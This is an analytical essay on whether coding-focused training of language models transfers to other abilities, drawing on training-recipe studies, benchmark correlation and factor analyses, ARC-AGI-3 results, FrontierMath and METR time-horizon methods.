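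None of these models trained on code. If coding practice works like math practice, we would expect it to greatly improve a small base model's general abilities at first, then stop helping with work that has no single right answer.

### From coding agents to non-code tasks

The experiments above used small models and mostly short problems. Amazon's recipe for a larger model, described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), includes training closer to how frontier developers train coding agents. Amazon put a base model with 106 billion parameters through eight successive stages of post-training. In the sixth, the model practiced as a coding agent.

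During that stage, the model's score rose from 65.6% to 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 38.8% to 40.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Chang and colleagues' summary of the stages gives each stage's effect only on the benchmarks it targeted, so for other skills we have to compare scores across several stages. Between the end of the fourth stage and the end of the eighth, the model's score rose from 94.5% to 95.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact written instructions, but fell from 77.8% to 76.9% on IFBench, a similar test. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of conversations with several turns, rose from 55.8% to 65.8%.

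These changes are weak evidence about whether coding practice improves other abilities. Practice as a coding agent was one of four stages in that stretch, and the other three may explain the better conversations. It also added only about 11 solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so even if half of that improvement had carried over to other abilities, it would have been hard to see. The last two stages, which covered web search and human preferences, changed the coding scores by as much as the coding stage had, lowering SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 points and raising Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 2.5.

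An earlier stage devoted to programming problems had a bigger effect, raising the score on the contest-style benchmark LiveCodeBench from 68.6% to 75.9%. From the start of that stage to the end of training, the model's math contest scores barely changed, going from 88.0% to 88.3% on AIME 2025 and from 87.4% to 86.7% on AIME 2026. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by two points. Later stages might have hidden a gain, but there is no sign that better programming made the model better at math.

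Chang and colleagues report that the training recipe changes results most in the domains where it provides the most training signal. The domain-by-domain view predicts this, but we would also expect it if transfer exists but is weaker than direct practice, because transfer can add little when a developer trains a model separately for each field.

The missing experiment is to give a model a large amount of practice in agentic coding alone, then test it on work such as drafting, planning and negotiation. A company that trains coding agents could run those tests cheaply on models it already has.

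### Mixing several kinds of training

Dario Amodei's argument for general ability depends on breadth of training, so if he is right, a varied mix should help more than code alone. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) compared three mixes for a model with 15 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with the same settings for each.

| Mix | Share of code | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
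|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 61.4% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| Math and code only | 50% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| Five fields, equal shares | 20% | 70.5% | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| Five fields, chosen shares | 25% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The three additional fields were logic puzzles, following instructions, and function calling (choosing the right software function and giving it the right inputs). Both five-field mixes produced better coding scores than the mix that was half code, so some training in other fields apparently improved the model's coding more than additional training on code did.

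The difference is about three and a half points on 315 problems and comes from one model, so the result needs to be replicated. Function calling is also close to programming. But a strict version of the domain-by-domain view wouldn't predict this result.

The results in the same table are less encouraging about transfer from code to other abilities. Training on math and code raised the coding score by almost six points but barely changed the scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Both tests depend heavily on knowing facts, which practice at solving problems doesn't supply.

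Li and colleagues, however, found that training on a combination of math and puzzles lowered coding scores. They concluded that developers need to design mixes carefully because the fields can conflict. Their models were half the size, and the added fields were different. Whether variety helps probably depends on which tasks a developer adds and whether code stays in the mix.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

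The training method seems to matter as much as the subject. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, reinforcement learning on math helped with every other kind of task they tested except graduate-level science questions (GPQA), where the score didn't change. Training the model to imitate math solutions made it worse at math and cut its GPQA score from 43.4% to 10.1%.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in math showed little improvement elsewhere. The paper also trained models on math alone and found that those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains to other tasks better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

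They trace the difference to whether training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning works this way, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often trains the model to reproduce text it would almost never have written. This changes the model's original behavior more, including useful behavior unrelated to math. Supervised learning also transferred well when it was on-policy, so the source of the examples seems to be what matters.

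This helps explain why small models trained for coding benchmarks sometimes lose other skills. It also suggests that a frontier developer relying mainly on reinforcement learning can get more transfer than results from models trained by imitation indicate.

But learning from another model's work doesn't always prevent transfer. Surge AI's office model was first trained to imitate Kimi K2.6, and it still improved at software. Later reinforcement learning may have repaired any damage from the imitation, or 3,000 examples may have been too few to cause much.

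### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability or draws it out

Several of these results suggest that the models already had abilities they weren't using. Reinforcement learning brings out an existing ability if it makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, and creates a new one if the model can then solve problems it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

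Suppose a model fixes a particular bug in 5% of its attempts, and training raises this to 60%. Its pass@1 score for that bug is then twelve times higher. But the original model would have fixed the bug at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so training could barely raise its pass@100 score.

According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the gain in pass@1 on reasoning tasks comes from concentrating probability on solutions the base model could already produce. If this explained the whole gain, the base model should catch up with the trained one as both get more attempts.

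Yin and colleagues ran a version of this test on 90 AIME problems. Their models trained on math and on conversation stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. This counts against the strongest form of the claim, but 32 attempts aren't many. A base model that finds a solution once in a thousand tries has only a 3% chance of finding it in 32, so it will usually look unable to solve the problem.

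The coding experiment at Surge AI leaves the same doubt. Before training, Kimi K2.7 Code solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, and afterward it solved five. This may not be new ability, because the model had only one attempt at each task. If it had been able to solve each of those five tasks a tenth of the time before training, it would still have had a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing all five. The near misses on DeepSWE also suggest that it already had most of the knowledge it needed. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what the model gained was "a way of finishing work".

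*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a companion paper to Surge AI's office experiment, gives a similar account. The office tasks contained nothing about the software projects in SWE-Bench Pro, so the model can't have learned about those projects from the tasks. It may instead have become more reliable at using what it learned in pre-training.

The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at existing ones matters less than it seems to on long projects. If a project takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the project without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The model could already do each step almost every time, but an employer would reasonably say that it had gained the ability to finish the project.

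If training mostly draws out ability the model already has, both sides of the dispute are partly right. A high coding score would then reflect both broad pre-training and practice in code that developers may not have given the model in other fields. The model might do poorly at, say, insurance claims because nobody had trained it to use what it knows about them. Someone would still have to do that work for each field, as the domain-by-domain view holds, but it could be cheap. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported, 363 tasks would cost between about $73,000 and $726,000, and 1,700 tasks between $340,000 and $3.4 million.

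AI could then spread into new kinds of work in much less time than the decades Robin Hanson expects, at least where models have already learned the necessary knowledge in pre-training.

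## Whether coding scores rise and fall with other scores

The experiments above follow one model through a change in its training. Another approach is to compare many finished models. If coding strength reflects general ability, the models that code best should also do best at mathematics, science questions and office tasks. Outsiders can check this without seeing any training data, because companies and independent testers publish scores for hundreds of models.

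### Correlations, components and factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If we plot models' scores on one benchmark against their scores on another, the correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling line, and about 0 when there is no trend. A rank correlation uses each model's place in the ranking instead of its score, so it doesn't matter whether the leader is ahead by one point or by thirty.

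Twenty benchmarks give 190 correlations, too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis condenses them. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If some models are better than others at everything, the first component will have a positive weight for every benchmark and will capture most of the differences.

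Factor analysis assumes that something we can't observe lies behind the scores. The simplest version has one common factor:

score = loading × common factor + remainder

Scores and the common factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average model. Each model has one value of the common factor, and each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If a model has a factor value of 1.5 and a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.9, the formula predicts a score of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. If the model scores 1.6, the remainder is 0.25. This remainder might come from skill that only this benchmark requires, heavy practice on similar tasks, memorized answers or luck, and the formula can't separate these causes.

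The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81%. If two benchmarks have only the factor in common, the correlation between them should be the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If two coding benchmarks with those loadings correlate at 0.85 instead, they share something besides the factor. That could be a separate coding ability, or some developers may have trained for both benchmarks and others for neither.

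Kearns (2025) illustrates this standard with mathematics in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If scores on one math benchmark correlated no more strongly with scores on a second math benchmark than with scores on a geography quiz, we would have no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from being good at benchmarks in general. Likewise, evidence of a separate coding ability would require scores on coding benchmarks to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on other subjects.

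Kearns also points out that principal component analysis has no remainder term. It treats the quirks of a single benchmark, such as odd wording or a strict answer format, as if they reflected the models' abilities. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

### How closely coding scores follow the rest

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks it tracks, using only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 elsewhere.

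Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other. Its newsletter reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks from the same category typically put about 80% of model pairs in the same order, and two from different categories about 75%.

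The small gap leaves only a little room for separate abilities in each category. However, these medians pool all four categories, so they don't show how much more closely coding benchmarks correlate with one another than with other benchmarks.

Greg Burnham's principal component analysis for Epoch AI also suggests that coding scores rise and fall with other scores. The first component captured about half the variation in scores, and all the weights Burnham lists for it are positive. Aider polyglot, a coding benchmark, has a weight of 0.29, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a science test. SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, has a lower weight of 0.23, but Aider polyglot's weight is a reason to doubt that coding is less tied to general ability than science is.

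Most models had scores for only some of the tests. Burnham left out models with fewer than eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar scores. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others, so it may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, such as simulated office work (0.42), operating a desktop computer (0.35) and building factories in the game Factorio (0.33). It had negative weights for questions about videos (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of Burnham's recognized the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

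Burnham attributes this component to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But SWE-bench Verified is not among the seven benchmarks that make up more than 80% of the component. The Claude models seem to stand out here for carrying out tasks on a computer, whether or not the task is programming. That could equally come from training on code or from training on desktop and office tasks.

A larger factor analysis found an even closer link between coding scores and other scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

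| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Share of variation due to the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Contest math | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
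| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | Conversations that require using tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The three coding benchmarks are spread through the table. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives their expected correlation, which is 0.85 for LiveCodeBench and SciCode and 0.87 for LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. So in the one-factor model, contest programming scores correlate with graduate-level science scores at least as strongly as with scores on another kind of programming.

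This is good evidence that models that code well also tend to do well on other standard benchmarks. But the set doesn't include SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench, the benchmark most like it, has more unexplained variation than the other two coding benchmarks. The remaining 30% could reflect noise, differences in harness, or an ability to work through long tasks, which most of the ten benchmarks don't test.

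A general factor also reflects only the tests used to calculate it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a human intelligence test that involves completing a grid of shapes. Scores on the version with images had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result suggests that the usual benchmarks could all miss the same ability.

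### The search for a separate coding ability

None of these analyses found a coding ability distinct from the common factor, but some had little chance of finding one. The clearest sign that coding scores vary independently of other scores comes from a very small sample.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He reports that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks are positive, averaging 0.82. In psychology, this pattern is the classic sign of general intelligence. But he also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that coding ability and hard general knowledge are nearly independent.

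The 28 correlations come from eight mostly older benchmarks that don't include MMLU-Pro. The figure of 0.04 comes from a different set of six benchmarks that does. All 15 correlations in that set are also positive, though 0.04 is only just above zero.

The correlation of 0.04 is also very uncertain. Krakauer doesn't say how many models had scores on both benchmarks, but it must be at least nine, because nine had scores on all six. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

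Another reason to doubt that coding and knowledge are independent is that HumanEval scores correlate with scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The correlation was at least 0.76 among 19 models, even after Krakauer allowed for their release dates. It would be strange for coding to follow one test of general knowledge closely and a similar test not at all. MMLU-Pro is newer, so most of the models with scores on it are probably recent ones that were already near the top of HumanEval. When nearly every model scores around 90%, the small differences between them are mostly noise.

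To look for more specialized abilities, Krakauer removed the first component from the 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations that remained between the benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that there is a tradeoff between knowledge and code in models.

The method automatically produces a negative average correlation, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so after removing it, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must therefore score below expectation on others. With five benchmarks that vary by similar amounts, the average correlation between the remaining scores will be about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities.

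The correlations between particular benchmarks may still be meaningful. HumanEval scores correlated positively with scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems (0.53), and negatively with scores on GPQA Diamond (−0.68). Krakauer interprets this as a split between carrying out procedures and reasoning. But an ability shared by short programming tasks and school math is not specific to coding. The split may just reflect difficulty, since early models could gain points on HumanEval and GSM8K when GPQA Diamond was still too hard for them.

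Krakauer also checked whether any second component was larger than chance would produce. He shuffled the scores thousands of times, measured the components in the shuffled data, and found that none of the real second components was large enough to count. On his main set of five benchmarks, however, no second component could have passed this check. If each benchmark counts as one unit of variation, the first component took 4.50 of the five units. That left only 0.50 for all the other components together, and the second needed more than 1.48 to pass.

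Haznitrama and colleagues chose one factor using the same kind of check, which may have had the same weakness, depending on how they ran it. A strong first factor can make a real but modest coding ability very hard to detect, particularly when only three of ten benchmarks involve code.

The Oxford thesis uses a much larger sample, but it can't show whether models have a separate coding ability. Kearns analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical expressions. One task is to name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, but none involves writing a program.

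A version of Epoch's index with four abilities instead of one includes coding benchmarks, but it has no coding axis either. SWE-Bench Pro and a benchmark of remote freelance work help define an axis for carrying out long tasks. The other axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests. This split resembles Epoch's second component, which also separated doing tasks from answering questions.

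But the four axes depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, for example that new releases usually improve on older ones in the same family, repeated runs produced different axes. The data also included human test-takers, so the axes partly reflect differences between people and models.

If the division between doing and answering is real, the phrase "coding ability" is somewhat misleading because it covers both. On HumanEval, a model writes a short answer in code, while on SWE-bench it works through a problem in an unfamiliar codebase. A model's SWE-bench score might then be a better predictor than its HumanEval score of how well it would file expense reports, but a worse predictor of how well it would do on a chemistry exam.

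### Why a strong common factor is not enough

Even perfect data showing one dominant factor would leave the dispute open. An invented example with two models from 2024 and two from 2026 shows why:

| Model | Year | Coding score | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 2024 | 24 | 18 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 82 |
| D | 2026 | 84 | 78 |

Across all four models, the correlation between coding and math scores is 0.99. The average score is 52 in coding and 50 in math. The models differ from these averages by −32, −28, 28 and 32 in coding and by −28, −32, 32 and 28 in math. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the results gives 3,584. The squared differences add up to 3,616 for each subject, and 3,584 divided by 3,616 is 0.99. In a principal component analysis, a single component would account for 99.6% of the variation.

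Within each year, though, the model with the higher coding score has the lower math score, so the correlation is −1 in both 2024 and 2026. (Two models always give a correlation of 1 or −1 unless their scores tie, so a real analysis would need more models.) Almost all of the overall correlation comes from the 60-point improvement between the two years.

That improvement could have come from a single underlying ability, as in Burnham's "deep" world, or from separate work on each subject, as in his "contingent" one. Either would produce the same table and the same common factor.

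Rank correlations are less extreme but have the same weakness. In the example, the rank correlation over all four models is 0.6, not far below Epoch's median of 0.68 between categories. Epoch warns about this weakness. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test.

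Release dates do account for much of the variation in real scores. For the five benchmarks in his main set, Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation.

Model size can create a common factor in the same way, even among models released on the same day. The models in Kearns's sample range from under a billion to over 140 billion parameters. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation, and size alone predicted almost half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best explained as a stand-in for size.

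That conclusion is too strong, because size leaves slightly more than half of the differences unexplained. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 but stayed well above zero. Kearns also summarizes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong general factor among 591 models and reported that size explained only 25% of the variation in that factor.

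Kearns also argues that the dominant factor broke up in a better statistical model. This model allowed size to influence the factors and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. It had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But using the S-shaped curve without any allowance for size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The breakup therefore came from the curve and doesn't show that the dominant factor was only measuring size.

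The effect of model size is hard to classify as either general ability or targeted training. A larger model may learn everything better because it has more capacity, which is close to what people mean by general ability. But this wouldn't imply that practice at coding helps with anything else.

Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical general factor, a pattern in test scores, from a single mental capacity that causes the pattern. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any such capacity if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

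Suppose a coding test draws equally on 60 small skills, a legal test draws equally on another 60, and the two sets have 36 skills in common. If ability at each skill is independent of ability at the others, the correlation between the tests will be 36/60, or 0.6. The tests then have a common factor even though no single ability lies behind both. Training on code could still help with law, but only by improving the 36 shared skills. A developer who raised the coding score by training only the other 24 coding skills would see no gain in law.

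### Comparisons within one generation

A more informative comparison uses models released at about the same time. In the invented example, this comparison would show that the models that were better at coding were worse at math. If the best coding models of a given year also do best at unrelated work, general progress over the years can't explain the link.

Krakauer did a rough version of this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Among the 19 models with complete scores, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. So, unlike the models in the example, real models that did better on coding than expected for their release dates usually did better than expected on knowledge and math as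 well.

He also analyzed two periods separately. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer believes the fall shows companies beginning to specialize. It might, but with seven models in each group, one or two unusual models could account for much of the change. For the period after September 2024, the share was 64%, but he had complete scores on four benchmarks for only four models, too few to test statistically.

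These results moderately support the claim that coding ability correlates with other abilities. But the coding scores come from HumanEval, and the newest models he could compare on all five benchmarks were early reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. Only about a fifth of the 39 models had a score on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the heavy training on agentic coding at issue in this dispute came later, so the correlation may have weakened since.

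One drawback of comparing models from a single generation is that there are few of them, because only a handful of companies release leading models in any six months. A correlation of 0.7 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.95. With 30 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.45 to 0.85, but reaching that number usually means including older or much smaller models, which brings back the problem that the comparison was meant to avoid.

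Models from the same months can also differ greatly, since companies often release a large, expensive model alongside a small, cheap one. The large one will usually score higher on both coding and law, so a sample with several such pairs will show a strong correlation whether or not coding skill helps with law.

Other problems make the correlation too low. Scores within a generation are close together, so measurement error matters more. Models A and B in the example differ by 4 points in coding, but on a benchmark of 500 tasks the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so their order could easily be due to luck. A benchmark that every leading model has nearly solved will seem unrelated to anything else. Different harnesses add noise, and so does unequal preparation, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found.

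A useful comparison is between two models that the same developer released close together, one with more training for code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly fit this description. GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2 on command-line tasks but not on professional knowledge work, though one such pair can't establish a rule.

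## How models that are strong at coding do on other tasks

The best coding models also do well on many tests unrelated to software. A simpler explanation than general ability may be that developers also trained the models on those tasks, or that the models solved them by writing programs.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs François Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, tried to rule out both explanations when it designed the latest one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to find out by experimenting what the guards do and what counts as winning.

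The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The scoring rewards a model for learning a game in few moves:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took to finish the level, and h is the number a typical successful human player needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. A model can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still get a low score. If it finished only the first three levels, taking twice the human number of actions on each, it would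 score 6/15 × 25%, or 10%.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the foundation's condition for keeping a game. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

In March 2026, the best model on ARC Prize's official ARC-AGI-3 test was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

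The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, where it had to work out the game afresh at every move, and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed.

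But memory can't explain the whole rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, since both come from the Standard harness. Astra's score is still eight times as high, and both models come from the same company.

### Whether the models wrote code to win

ARC Prize gives models no tools in the official test. A company could run its own tools behind its interface, where ARC Prize can't see them, but ARC Prize mentions only memory features in its account of the Provider Adapter. Astra therefore probably didn't get either of its scores by running programs.

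ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat with the guards and another for the moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Other developers' systems work in a similar way. One of them, Tycho, can have a second agent build a runnable model of each game, and it has a score of 100% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. But its developers reported that score themselves, and it covers only the 25 public games, which anyone can study in advance.

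Even without tools, Astra's notes looked a little like code. It recorded plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" and tracked coordinates, rules and turns in shorthand. Programmers often have to turn a confusing scene into exact rules, so this habit could have come from training in coding, but it could also have come from mathematics. Telling which would require a version of Astra with less coding practice.

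### Whether developers trained for the games

ARC Prize believes that developers, on purpose or not, trained their models in ways that undermined its two earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to colors by the numbers that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the numbering. So Claude Opus 5's scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which The Decoder reported, are weak evidence that it can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

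For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, in two sets of 55. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them. An early experiment suggests that this helps, because a handcrafted harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another.

But ARC Prize can't see what OpenAI trained Astra on, and a developer could build hundreds of its own games in the same format. OpenAI published its study of the harness about five weeks before it released Astra, so it was paying attention to the benchmark, but this doesn't show that it trained for the test. Even if it did, Astra still had to work out private games that were unlike the public ones, which takes more than remembering answers.

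The result is harder to interpret under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, which takes into account what a system practiced beforehand. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That is very efficient learning within a game, but the action count leaves out Astra's earlier practice. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

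Two months earlier, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a less encouraging result from EBR-bench, a new benchmark in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. It found little evidence that the models learned from experience. EBR-bench tests whether a model improves from one attempt to the next, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it learns within a single game. The July results also came before Astra, so a newer model might do better.

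### Mathematics and expert questions

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Astra later scored 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the increase.

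A model can excel at both code and mathematics, but high scores on both don't show why. Developers also train models directly on math, and many problems are easier for a model that can write a program to test a guess. We would expect a high math score whether models have general ability or learn each domain separately.

Humanity's Last Exam is more informative about code as a tool, because developers report scores with and without tools. It consists of expert-level questions in many subjects. "With tools" typically means that the model can search the web and run programs. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the companies' own documents:

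| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Last Exam, no tools | Last Exam, with tools | OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 59.0% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 56.8% | 64.7% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 49.8% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 52.2% | 78.7% |

Tools added 5 to 11 points, some of which must have come from web search, so writing programs accounts for only a small part of these scores.

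When the models take the exam without tools, they rank in the same order as on SWE-Bench Pro, as we would expect if coding scores reflect general ability. But coding practice doesn't teach models facts, so the rankings more likely match because the better models are larger or had more pre-training. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that open models' accuracy on its knowledge test was strongly related to their size. It suggested that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, might be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

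The match does not hold for newer models. In OpenAI's own table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% with tools on the exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and Astra scores 57.2%. OpenAI had no reason to favor a rival, so the gap is probably real. Yet Astra does better than almost anyone expected on the hardest math problems.

### Using a desktop computer

Until recently, models were weak at operating a computer with a mouse and a screen. The four models in the table above now score between 78.7% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original version of OSWorld.

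OSWorld 2.0 is a harder successor to OSWorld. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reports from Anthropic's figures that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% in strict mode, which counts only tasks the model completed in full. Opus 5 was about five points behind. Partial scoring would give higher scores, because a model that meets nine of a task's ten requirements might earn 90% instead of nothing. Someone who wants an expense claim filed will usually care more about the strict score.

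The 41.7% score shouldn't be compared with older OSWorld 2.0 scores, because the task files have changed. It also includes a zero for each task where Anthropic's safeguards stopped the model, so it may understate what the model can do.

Targeted training is a plausible reason for the progress on desktop tasks, since developers can buy practice copies of websites and office programs. Coding skill may have helped too, since a model that can open a command line can rename 200 files with one line of code.

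OpenAI's new test of everyday tasks, such as shopping and planning meals for a parent with diabetes, also shows a large gain. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, Astra scored 80%, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which came out nine months earlier. These tasks are very different from fixing bugs in SymPy, but OpenAI designed the test and could easily have trained Astra on similar requests.

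### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

We can't tell from percentage scores whether models are worse at using a desktop than at coding, because one test may have harder tasks. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to put different fields on one scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* measures tasks by how long they take a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it succeeds at half the time.

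To estimate a horizon h, METR assumed that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as t grows. On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and 65% of half-hour tasks.

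For some benchmarks, METR had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks, so it could estimate both the horizon h and β. For others it had only a total score, so it assumed that β was 0.6 and looked for the h that would produce that score. This method can give large errors, especially when the horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's tasks.

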